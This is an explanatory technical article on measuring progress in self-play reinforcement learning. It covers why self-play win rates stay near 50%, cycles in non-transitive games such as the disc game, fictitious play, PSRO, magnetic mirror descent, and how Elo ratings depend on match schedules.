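# Measuring the progress of self-play agents with Elo ratings, exploitability and Nash averaging

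## What is self-play, and why does the win rate not show progress?

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, and credits it with producing strategies beyond human expertise. The best-known case is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which learned chess, shogi and Go with a single architecture. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this was a surprise because the game-specific approach had worked well for chess and shogi until then.

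Self-play in rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a program starts by playing rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Over a few thousand games against a copy of itself, paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, scissors wins 30% and loses 40%, and rock breaks even. So the training algorithm makes paper a little more likely and scissors a little less. It then replaces the old copy with a copy of the updated program, and the games start again. Once paper is the most common move, scissors wins more often than it loses, so the updates make scissors more likely. A chess or Go program goes through the same loop with a neural network in place of the three percentages.

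Real systems often vary the opponent. In *PyTAG* (2024), a research framework for tabletop games, agents play against opponents drawn from their last ten saved versions, with the newest chosen about half the time.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

An *agent* here means the program at one fixed setting of its parameters, so a training run produces a long series of agents. A *checkpoint* is a saved agent from that series. An agent's *strategy* is its complete rule for choosing moves. "Always rock" is a pure strategy. A *mixed strategy*, such as the 40-30-30 program's, assigns probabilities to pure strategies.

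A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains the other loses. It is *symmetric* if both players have the same strategies to choose from and the payoffs don't depend on which player takes which side. Chess is not quite symmetric because White moves first, but a two-game match in which each agent plays White once is symmetric.

A *payoff matrix* gives the expected result of every strategy against every other. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the row player are:

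| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The same kind of table works for trained agents. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) treat each neural network as one strategy, with its own row and column. The entry for agent A against agent B is either A's probability of winning minus one half or A's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Log-odds are 0 for an even match, about 1.1 for an agent that wins 75% of its games and about −1.1 for its opponent. With either measure, the entry for B against A is the same number with the sign reversed.

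A game is *transitive* if each agent can be given a single strength number so that the agent with the higher number beats the one with the lower. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, so no such numbers exist.

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. Against the 40-30-30 program it is "always paper", which gains 0.1 points a game on average. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. In any symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, but it may not win much. Against "always rock" the equal mixture only breaks even, while "always paper" wins every game. Being hard to beat is therefore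 a different skill from beating a particular opponent, and measures of progress differ in which skill they reward.

### Why an agent and its copy always come out even

If φ(v, w) is the expected payoff of agent v against agent w, then φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v) in a symmetric zero-sum game. When an agent plays a copy of itself, this becomes φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) = 0. If a draw counts as half a win, every agent therefore has an expected score of 50% against its own copy.

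This argument does not depend on skill. The 40-30-30 program beats its copy in 33% of games, loses 33% and draws 34%. "Always rock" draws every game. The unbeatable equal mixture wins a third, loses a third and draws a third. A beginner's chess program would also split the points with its copy, and so would a world-champion program. Evenly matched games help training, because a program that wins or loses every game gets little guidance about which moves to change. But the reward from these games can't be used to measure improvement, because its expected value is the same on the first day of training and the last.

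The share of outright wins can even fall as play gets better. In the *PyTAG* experiments, the self-play win rate in tic-tac-toe dropped to nearly zero during training, because competent players tie. In most of the other games it stayed close to 50%, and *PyTAG* concluded that it gave little insight into how the agents were improving. *PyTAG* therefore tested the newest agent every 20,000 steps against three outside programs: one that moves at random, one that looks one move ahead, and one that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move.

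In these tests, the self-play win rate did not indicate whether the agent was improving against outside programs. In the card game Exploding Kittens, the self-play win rate stayed near 50%, and the agent won about 30% of its games against the tree-search program, with no visible improvement during the run. In Stratego, the self-play win rate fluctuated, yet the agent soon beat all the outside programs consistently. Each test used only five games per opponent, so single points on the test curves are unreliable, but the contrast between the two games is large.

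An agent's win rate against a slightly older version of itself can still reveal little of its progress. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a negotiation game, and measured how often the model beat its own version from 16 training steps earlier. The win rate was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Those figures alone would not reveal how much self-play improved results against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across six games, three of them not used in training, the untrained base model won an average of 18.7% against Gemini, and a model trained by self-play on all three training games won 59.5%.

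A rising win rate would not have proved progress either. Liu and colleagues trained another model against a smaller Gemini model, and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. They thought the model was exploiting a static opponent rather than continuing to learn, partly because it improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model did. A win rate depends on both agents, and both change during self-play. An agent trained against a fixed opponent may learn only that opponent's habits.

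### Three claims of progress

People who say that a self-play agent is "getting better" may mean that it beats its predecessor, that it beats all its predecessors, or that it beats opponents it has never met. Rock-paper-scissors shows that an agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose training takes an agent from "always rock" to "always paper" and then to "always scissors". Scissors beats paper, its immediate predecessor, but loses to rock, the agent before that. If training had stopped at paper, the final agent would beat every predecessor, since rock is the only one, but lose to scissors, an opponent it had never met.

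According to Balduzzi and colleagues, self-play in its simplest form assumes that an agent which beats the last version will also beat all the earlier ones, and this assumption fails in non-transitive games. They also point out that results within a population don't show how an agent would do against opponents outside it. In a population of only rock and paper, rock looks worthless, but when scissors is added, rock becomes part of a cycle. Any agent that seems dominated may likewise belong to a cycle whose other members haven't all been found.

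The usual way to check an agent against its predecessors, described in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), is to freeze copies of the agent at intervals, play every copy against every other, and look through the resulting table for signs that the agent has lost the ability to beat old opponents or is cycling through the same strategies. The number of matchups grows with the square of the number of checkpoints.

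*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) tested agents that play simulated badminton against 30 fixed opponents saved at regular intervals, with 200 rallies for each pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones. Some of the exceptions may be noise, because with 200 rallies an estimated win rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and Ding describes non-transitivity only as "possible". Ding also warns that an agent can improve against its current pool of opponents while getting worse against an older style.

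An agent's results against its past versions are easy to overinterpret. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program whose newest network plays against a pool of its past networks. A curve built from those results rose in nearly a straight line, and the QZero researchers took this to mean that the agent was still improving steadily. That is a reasonable reading of its strength relative to its past networks, but evidence of its strength against anyone else has to come from other games, such as the ones it played online against humans.

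Researchers in evolutionary computing met this problem well before the current wave of self-play. They studied coevolution, in which two populations of simulated creatures, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. A predator's score depends on the prey it faces at the time, so a flat score can mean that nothing is changing or that both sides are improving at the same rate. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) proposed matching the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations.

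That remedy tests an agent against its ancestors but not against unfamiliar opponents, an objection Miconi (2009) raised in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*. Miconi distinguished local progress (better performance against current opponents), historical progress (against previous opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). These terms match the three claims above closely, but not exactly, because Miconi asks whether the new agent does better than the old one against a given set of opponents, which it can do without beating all of them. Miconi argued that treating historical progress as global progress amounts to using the training set as a test set, and that the field's standard analyses, including Cliff and Miller's, encouraged this mistake. Simione and Nolfi (2019) also warn that even prolonged progress against competitors does not imply global progress.

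More historical progress can also come with less global progress. In predator-and-prey experiments in the 1990s, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano made each generation face past champions of the other side as well as the current one. The resulting individuals beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some conditions they lost to rivals that had evolved without facing past champions.

Any claim about how an agent plays against unfamiliar opponents therefore needs to be tested in matches against such opponents. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the program plays separate matches against Stockfish, a strong conventional chess engine limited to a fixed amount of search, and plays each opening twice with colours reversed. The *PyTAG* tests against outside programs serve the same purpose, and they revealed a case where skill did not transfer to a new opponent. In earlier work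 with the framework, tic-tac-toe agents trained directly against the random and one-move-ahead programs won at least 96% of their games against them. Those agents did not do well against the tree-search program, which they had never played.

Even so, a few outside programs are a tiny sample of the possible opponents, and someone has to choose them. Balduzzi and colleagues write that agents should get stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

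### Three numbers, and what they might show

Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a help page for the game engine's agent-training toolkit, advises developers to ignore cumulative reward, because it depends entirely on the opponent's skill, and to track the Elo rating instead. This rating should rise steadily if training is working.

An *Elo rating* is one number per agent, fitted so that differences between the numbers predict win probabilities. An agent's *exploitability* is the value of the game (what equilibrium play would earn) minus what the agent earns against a best response. *Nash averaging* scores each agent by its average result against a Nash equilibrium mixture of the agents being compared. If there are several such mixtures, it uses the most evenly spread one, which has the maximum entropy.

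Elo ratings, exploitability and Nash averaging each measure an agent against different opponents, so they can conflict when strategies beat one another in cycles. The first question is therefore what each one measures. The second, which is separate from whether the agent wins, is whether a rising Elo rating, a falling exploitability or a better Nash average is evidence that the agent has a *stable objective*, meaning one fixed ranking of outcomes that its behaviour serves across opponents and situations. This question arises because a rating that climbs throughout training can look like a sign that the agent is pursuing a goal more and more effectively.

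## When does self-play make an agent stronger, and when does it only cycle?

Self-play changes an agent thousands of times, and whether those changes make it stronger depends on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game, in which improvements accumulate, and a cyclic game, in which an agent's wins over some opponents are offset by losses to others. Most games have both components.

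### Splitting a payoff matrix in two

A table of results between agents can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part using each agent's average result against everyone in the table. For each pair of agents, the transitive part is the difference between their averages, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting that difference from the pair's original result.

Suppose an early, a middle and a late checkpoint play one another. Late beats middle in 80% of games and middle beats early in 80%, but late beats early in only 35%. With win probability minus one half as the payoff, the matrix is:

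| | Late | Middle | Early | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late** | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Middle** | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Early** | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.05 |

The transitive part gives late an edge of 0.05 over middle and 0.10 over early, and middle an edge of 0.05 over early. Subtracting these edges leaves a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, but with smaller margins: late beats middle, middle beats early and early beats late, each by 0.25. Late has the highest row average even though it loses to early, and the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part in every pairing.

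The result depends on which agents are in the table. Adding a second copy of early would lower late's average to 0 and raise middle's to 0.075, the highest of the three. The result also depends on whether the table holds win rates or log-odds. If late had beaten early in 94% of games, as Elo's model predicts from two steps of 80%, the three agents would have a plain order. A table of win rates would still show a cyclic remainder of about 0.05, because win probabilities can't go above 1 and so don't add up along a chain. With log-odds, the remainder would vanish, which is one reason to use them when the row averages are meant to serve as Elo ratings. A small remainder in a table of win rates is therefore weak evidence of a cycle. Finding three agents that beat one another in a circle is better evidence.

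### Why self-play works when strength is one number

In a transitive game, agent v's score against agent w is φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), where f is an agent's strength. Training changes v but not w, so the agent can score more against any opponent only by raising f(v). Training against a beginner therefore pushes the agent's parameters in the same direction as training against a champion. If each new version beats its predecessor, f rises every time, so the latest version beats all the earlier ones.

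In such a game, training against a fixed opponent would work as well as self-play. Self-play has an advantage when the payoff is a win probability that levels off near 0 and 1, as in Elo's model. The direction of improvement is still the same against every opponent, but the size of the gradient is now proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of winning. That product is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when the agent wins 99% of its games, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller in the lopsided match. Self-play keeps the matches even, which is why Balduzzi and colleagues consider it well suited to these games.

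### The disc game

They illustrate the opposite case with the *disc game*. Each agent is a point v = (v1, v2) in a disc, and its payoff against w is φ(v, w) = v1w2 − v2w1. This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise. The agent at the centre ties with everyone. Three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the winning margins grow with the size of the circle.

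For a fixed opponent w, the payoff rises at rate w2 as v1 increases and at rate −w1 as v2 increases. The best direction of change is therefore (w2, −w1), which depends only on the opponent, whereas in a transitive game it depends only on the agent. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) start from this property in *Disc Game Dynamics* and show that a combination of disc games can represent essentially any symmetric zero-sum game, exactly or as closely as one likes. The cycling described below is therefore a component of many games.

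In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so w = v and each step moves the agent from v to v + η(v2, −v1), where η is the step size. The new agent's payoff against the old one is η(v1² + v2²), which is positive everywhere except at the centre, so each new agent beats the previous one. But the step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so the agent moves around the centre. With η = 0.1, each step turns it clockwise by about 5.7 degrees, and a full turn takes about 63 steps.

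For an agent that starts at distance 1 from the centre of a sufficiently large disc, the payoffs are:

| Step | Against the previous version | Against the starting version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 31 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 47 | 0.16 | −1.26 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

From step 32 until the turn is complete, the agent loses to the version it started from. Someone who tested each new version only against the previous one would still record 64 wins in a row, by growing margins.

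The margins grow because each step also takes the agent about 0.5% further from the centre, the only point that no opponent can beat. As the agent moves away, both its wins and its losses get larger. It drifts because its steps have finite size; with infinitely small steps, it would stay on its circle. According to Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, the same happens in the replicator dynamic, the most widely used model of a population under selection. When the equilibrium uses every strategy, the population stays at a constant distance from it in continuous time but moves away from it in discrete time.

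Biologists study a related problem under the name *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's reproductive success depends on how common the other types are. Sewall Wright recognised that such selection can lower a population's mean fitness, as the review *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* explains with a model of two genotypes. Suppose type A makes up a share p of the population and has fitness 3 − 2p, while type B has fitness 2 − 2p. A always does better than B, so it spreads, but the mean fitness is 2 − p and falls from 2 to 1 as A takes over. In a symmetric zero-sum game the population's mean payoff is always zero, so selection cannot raise it. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues conclude that such populations optimise no fixed objective, because the objective changes along with the population. In *Adaptive evolution of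 nontransitive fitness in yeast*, biologists followed one yeast population through four successive takeovers by new types, and a clone from generation 1,000 then lost in direct competition with the original ancestor. They had evolved about 600 populations, so this single case doesn't show that such reversals are common. Frequency dependence itself may be common, since *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports it throughout a set of single and double mutants of the bacterium *E. coli*.

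### How cyclic are real games?

Chess and Go combine the strength ordering of a ladder with the cycles of a disc game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of about the same strength. In their picture, the shape is narrow at the top because few styles survive at the highest level, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. Most of the cycles are in the wide middle.

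"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses players who spend the first part of the game exchanging identity numbers. Each player fills its own half of the board, which has 180 free points, and the order of its moves encodes its number. There are more than 2^1000 such orders. Once both players know both numbers, they look up who should win in a prearranged table, then play on or resign to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the same method works for any pattern among 47 strategies.

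The strategies in the proof are weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that people are unlikely to use them. The bound shows that games such as Go are not transitive throughout, but it doesn't show how often a training run would run into a cycle.

For that they needed samples of more ordinary play. They built agents from standard search programs, varying how far the programs looked ahead and using different random seeds to vary their style. They also included programs that tried to lose. After removing duplicates, they had roughly 1,000 agents per game for small games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They then sorted the agents into *Nash clusters*. The first cluster contains every agent that has positive weight in a Nash equilibrium of the whole set. Removing those agents and computing the equilibrium of the rest gives the next cluster, and so on. A transitive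 game has clusters of one agent each, and large clusters indicate cycles. In all the real games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields that is mainly of theoretical interest, the clusters kept growing with strength.

Their next experiment tested how this shape affects training. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such agent to make the test hard. In the real games, small populations cycled. Larger ones became stronger before they got stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size the process reached the best agents in almost all experiments. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling, while in an artificial game built from Elo ratings, a population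 of one was enough to prevent it.

But search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the analysis with human games from two online servers, including 120,000 games a month from Lichess, the larger one. They grouped players by Elo rating and treated each group as one strategy. On both servers and in every year they examined, Nash clusters were largest and three-way cycles most numerous between 1300 and 1700 Elo. In the replacement experiment, populations of 50 or more converged.

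The peak is consistent, but its meaning is less clear. Each bin mixes the styles of all players with similar ratings, so a cycle among bins need not match a cycle among styles that individuals could adopt. When two bins had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by Elo ratings. Those predictions contain no cycles, and missing results are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so this procedure may explain some of the narrowing at the two ends.

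Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied almost the same method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Cycles were most common among rating bins with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6. They also matched three successive checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program trained by self-play, and describe the three as a cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pairing had at least 100 games, but with 100 games a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The checkpoint that won 54% could easily be the weaker one in that pairing, in which case there would be no cycle. The result therefore only suggests that self-play cycles in a board game, and a few thousand more games per pairing would settle the question.

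Results from sampled strategies only partly apply to learned ones. Cycles among search programs or human players prove that the game allows cycles at that level of play, but a learning algorithm may not go through them, because its training may start above the skill levels where cycles are most common or may never produce the styles involved. The lack of cycles in a sample proves even less about a learner, which can find strategies that neither a search program nor a person would try.

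Czarnecki and colleagues analysed 900 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and again found the spinning-top shape, but they warn that it describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft. DeepMind trained later agents to beat earlier ones, which never had a chance to adapt. The first agents therefore look as if they were trying to lose, which produces the shape's narrow bottom.

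Training conditions can also affect how cyclic the learned agents are. *VGC-Bench* (2025) compared Pokémon-playing agents, most of them learned, after training with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. The agents' results against each other became more transitive as the number of teams grew, although the rules stayed the same.

The simplest check on a training run is to play the final agent against all its saved checkpoints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) did this for three runs, with 1,000 games per pairing. In each run, the final agent won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint. This is good evidence against the extreme cycling of the disc game, where the agent loses to half its earlier versions. It is weaker evidence of steady progress, because a draw counts as much as a win and the test leaves out matches between earlier checkpoints.

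### What stops the cycling

Researchers have three main ways to make self-play converge in games with cycles. Each has a different mathematical guarantee, and only one of the guarantees is about the newest agent.

The oldest method is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*).

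The moves keep cycling. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) works out the sequence for rock-paper-scissors, with ties broken in the order rock, paper, scissors. The player chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. After 900 rounds the totals are 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors. A best response to that average gains only 0.02 points a game, and after 90,000 rounds the gain is a tenth of that. But the player's strategy in each round is still a single move, which an opponent who knew it could beat every time. Only the average over the whole history provably improves, so a developer who saves just the newest network loses the guarantee. To keep it, the developer has to deploy a mixture of old agents or train a network to imitate that mixture.

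In deep reinforcement learning, the usual form trains the newest agent against opponents drawn uniformly from its past versions. According to the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this overcomes the cycles but can waste many games on opponents too weak to teach the agent anything. A common refinement picks each opponent with a probability that depends on the agent's chance of beating it, so training can concentrate on the difficult ones.

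Fictitious play gives every past agent the same weight. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) instead weights the agents in a population by a Nash equilibrium of the game between them, trains a new agent against that mixture, and adds it to the population. In a transitive game the mixture contains only the best agent, so PSRO reduces to ordinary self-play.

Here the population provably improves. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that adding a new agent that beats the mixture enlarges the set of results that mixtures of the population can produce, and that enlarging this set never makes a population worse against any other population if each side picks its best mixture. The newest agent has no such guarantee and may lose badly to some older ones. If the game is finite and every response is a true best response, the process ends at a Nash equilibrium. Neural networks learn only approximate best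 responses, so that result does not strictly apply to them.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved a related result that helps explain their experiments with population size. If a population contains an entire Nash cluster, any agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. Because the population already covers every style at that level, a new agent can't beat all of it just by switching to another style in the same cycle. In their experiments, a new agent only had to beat the population on average, which is a weaker condition.

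PSRO can stop adding agents too early. In the disc game, any three agents that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle around the centre have a mixture that no new agent can beat. The population then stops growing, even though agents further out would win by larger margins against a weak opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that trains each agent only against those it already beats or ties, so that agents build on their strengths.

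That variant can miss a stronger move, as Perez Nieves and colleagues show by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that gains 0.4 against each of the other three. The agent that plays rock trains only against rock and scissors, and its best reply stays among the original three moves because beating scissors earns 1 and the fourth move earns only 0.4. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the algorithm never finds the move that beats all three. Standard PSRO finds it because the original moves earn nothing against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while the fourth earns 0.4.

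In xiangqi, Li and colleagues combined population training with tree search and reached a win rate above 85% against a standard AlphaZero program. They also trained AlphaZero opponents as approximate best responses, which won 8.41% of games against the population-trained agent and 25.53% against standard AlphaZero. The population-trained agent was therefore harder to beat, but it was also stronger overall, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding cycles.

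A developer who wants a single reliable network, without a population or an archive, can change the update rule. Under mirror descent, a standard family of update rules, only the average of the policies over time converges to equilibrium, as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. The latest policy can keep moving, and *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) notes that it can behave chaotically even in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) studied a version called *magnetic mirror descent* in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the new policy maximises expected payoff minus two penalties, one for moving away from the current policy and one for distance from a reference policy called the magnet. They proved that if the steps are small enough, the latest policy's distance from a regularised equilibrium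 falls by at least a fixed factor at every step.

In the disc game, with the magnet at the centre, this means the agent makes the same self-play move and then divides its coordinates by 1 + αη, where α is the strength of the pull. When α and η are both 0.1, the agent still turns 5.7 degrees a step, but its distance from the centre shrinks by about 0.5% a step instead of growing by that amount. After one full turn it is 27% closer to the centre, and it keeps spiralling towards that unbeatable point.

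Both runs have the same pattern of wins and losses. Dividing the coordinates doesn't change the agent's angle, so the magnetic agent also beats its predecessor at every step and loses to its starting version from step 32 to step 63. One agent is approaching the unbeatable point while the other is moving away from it. This difference shows up in the margins of victory, which shrink in the first case and grow in the second, but not in a list of who won each match.

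The drawback of this guarantee is that the regularised equilibrium is a compromise between winning and staying near the magnet. It coincides with the Nash equilibrium here only because the magnet is already at the centre. Moving the magnet to distance 1 makes the agent settle about 0.1 from the centre, where opponents can still beat it. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent in games with hidden information, states that with a fixed magnet the agent's exploitability generally stays above zero however long training lasts. Weakening the pull over time, or moving the magnet towards the current policy, might remove the remaining error, but *NashDreamer* reports no known proof that either method converges.

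The proof also applies only to policies that list a probability for every choice, not to neural networks. The evidence for networks is experimental. Sokota and colleagues trained agents by self-play on small versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves, and the agents' estimated exploitability fell during training.

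## What does an Elo rating measure when strategies form cycles?

In the disc game, the self-play agent moved in a circle, although each new version beat the one before it 64 times in a row. Elo ratings computed from those 64 matches would have risen at every step, but ratings from a tournament between all 64 versions would not have risen steadily. Both would be valid Elo ratings of the same agents, so readers need to know which matches went into a rating curve and how the fitting procedure uses them to interpret it.

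### From match results to ratings

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess. It predicts the chance p that agent A beats agent B from the difference between their ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the predicted odds by ten, so the difference equals the predicted log-odds times about 174. In Unity's example, an agent rated 2100 has an 85% chance of beating one rated 1800. A 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1, corresponds to a difference of 191 points.

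After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − p), and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. With K = 16, the 2100-rated agent gains 2.4 points for beating the 1800-rated one and loses 13.6 for losing to it.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that this rule is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The error on one game is −S ln p − (1 − S) ln(1 − p), which is small if the ratings predicted the actual result with high probability. The slope of this error with respect to A's rating, measured in log-odds, is p − S. Gradient descent moves a parameter against the slope, so it adds a multiple of S − p to the rating, as Elo's rule does. Elo ratings therefore move towards the values that best predict the matches that take place, and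 they measure strength only in that sense.

K acts as the learning rate. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes K as setting a rating's memory, roughly 400/K games, and tests the effect of changing it. The paper's agent played 1,147 games of Generals.io, an online strategy game. With K = 10, the lower bound on the agent's lead over the other players was 66 points. The same games gave lower bounds of −7 with K = 20 and −102 with K = 40, so only the smallest K supported the conclusion that the agent was ahead.

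A large K also makes ratings change more when an agent wins by luck. In Unity's tutorial, two equally skilled tennis agents start at 1200, one of them wins a point, and the ratings become 1208 and 1192. The winner's skill has not changed, though Unity comments that the agent is now a little better.

### Many tables, one set of ratings

Suppose every agent plays every other equally often, for long enough that luck averages out. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the ratings stop changing exactly when each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Different sets of individual results therefore give the same ratings if each agent's total is the same. With 30 checkpoints there are 435 pairings but only 29 independent rating differences, so the ratings cannot preserve most of the information in the payoff matrix.

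For three agents, these results all give equal ratings:

| | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenly matched** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Mild cycle** | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the ratings predict a 50% chance of winning for matches whose outcome is certain. The ratings leave out the cyclic part of the payoff matrix from the previous section because averaging removes it.

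*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also gives the condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce every pairwise win probability exactly. For any three agents A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, of B beating C and of C beating A must sum to zero. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so each has odds of 3 to 1. The odds of A beating C must then be 9 to 1, which is a 90% win rate. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no set of ratings can match all three win rates.

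At 80% there is still no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. The condition is much stricter than transitivity, and Elo can even rank players in the wrong order when a transitive game breaks it. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* with a family of three-player games. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Only player 1 is favored against both opponents, but player 1's win rates add up to 1.10 and player 2's to 1.40, so Elo ranks player 2 first, about 77 points above player 1. These ratings imply a 61% chance that player 2 beats player 1, but the actual chance is 45%.

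In self-play, a checkpoint that narrowly beats all its rivals could easily rank below one that beats the weak ones by a wide margin, because a fitted Elo rating depends on how often a checkpoint wins against each opponent.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, found a remedy for transitive games. They squash the payoffs so that a narrow win and a crushing win count almost the same, fit the ratings, and then undo the squashing. They proved that enough squashing gives the correct order. In the extreme, the method ranks agents by how many opponents they beat. That order is correct in a transitive game, but it is sensitive to close pairings, where a few lucky games can change who appears to be ahead. The method also doesn't help with cycles like those in the table above, where every agent beats one opponent and loses to one.

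### The same agents under three schedules

So far every agent has played every other equally often, which is rare outside a deliberate tournament. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the log-odds condition fails, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings for the same agents. Playing more games doesn't remove the difference.

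Their proof treats each agent as a point and draws a line between any two that play each other. If the lines connect all the agents without forming a loop, there is exactly one path between any two agents, and the ratings can match every result perfectly by adding up log-odds along the path. If the log-odds don't sum to zero around some triple, two paths between the same pair of agents give different totals, so the gap between their ratings depends on which path the schedule contains.

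The simplest such schedule gives a *chain rating*, computed only from matches between each checkpoint and the one before it. Suppose a training run cycles through three strategies, so that checkpoint 4 plays exactly like checkpoint 1, checkpoint 5 like checkpoint 2, and so on. Each checkpoint beats its predecessor 75% of the time. Since checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 3 at that rate and plays exactly like checkpoint 1, checkpoint 3 wins only 25% of its games against checkpoint 1.

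The chain rating rises 191 points a step, so after nine steps checkpoint 10 stands about 1,718 points above checkpoint 1. That gap implies odds of 3^9, or 19,683 to 1, in favor of checkpoint 10. But the two play identically, so each would win half the games.

If the first nine checkpoints play a full round robin, they all get the same rating. Each one beats three opponents 75% of the time, loses to three others 75% of the time, and breaks even with its two copies. (A tenth checkpoint would upset the balance, because duplicates inflate the rating of whoever beats them.)

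Now suppose each checkpoint plays the two before it, winning 75% of its games against the more recent one and 25% against the older one. The older opponent is two steps back, so the losses to it have twice as much effect on the slope of the fitted ratings. In a long run, the fitted rating falls by about 35 points per checkpoint.

| Who plays whom | Change in rating per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Each checkpoint plays the previous one | +191 |
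| The first nine checkpoints all play one another | 0 |
| Each checkpoint plays the previous two | about −35 |

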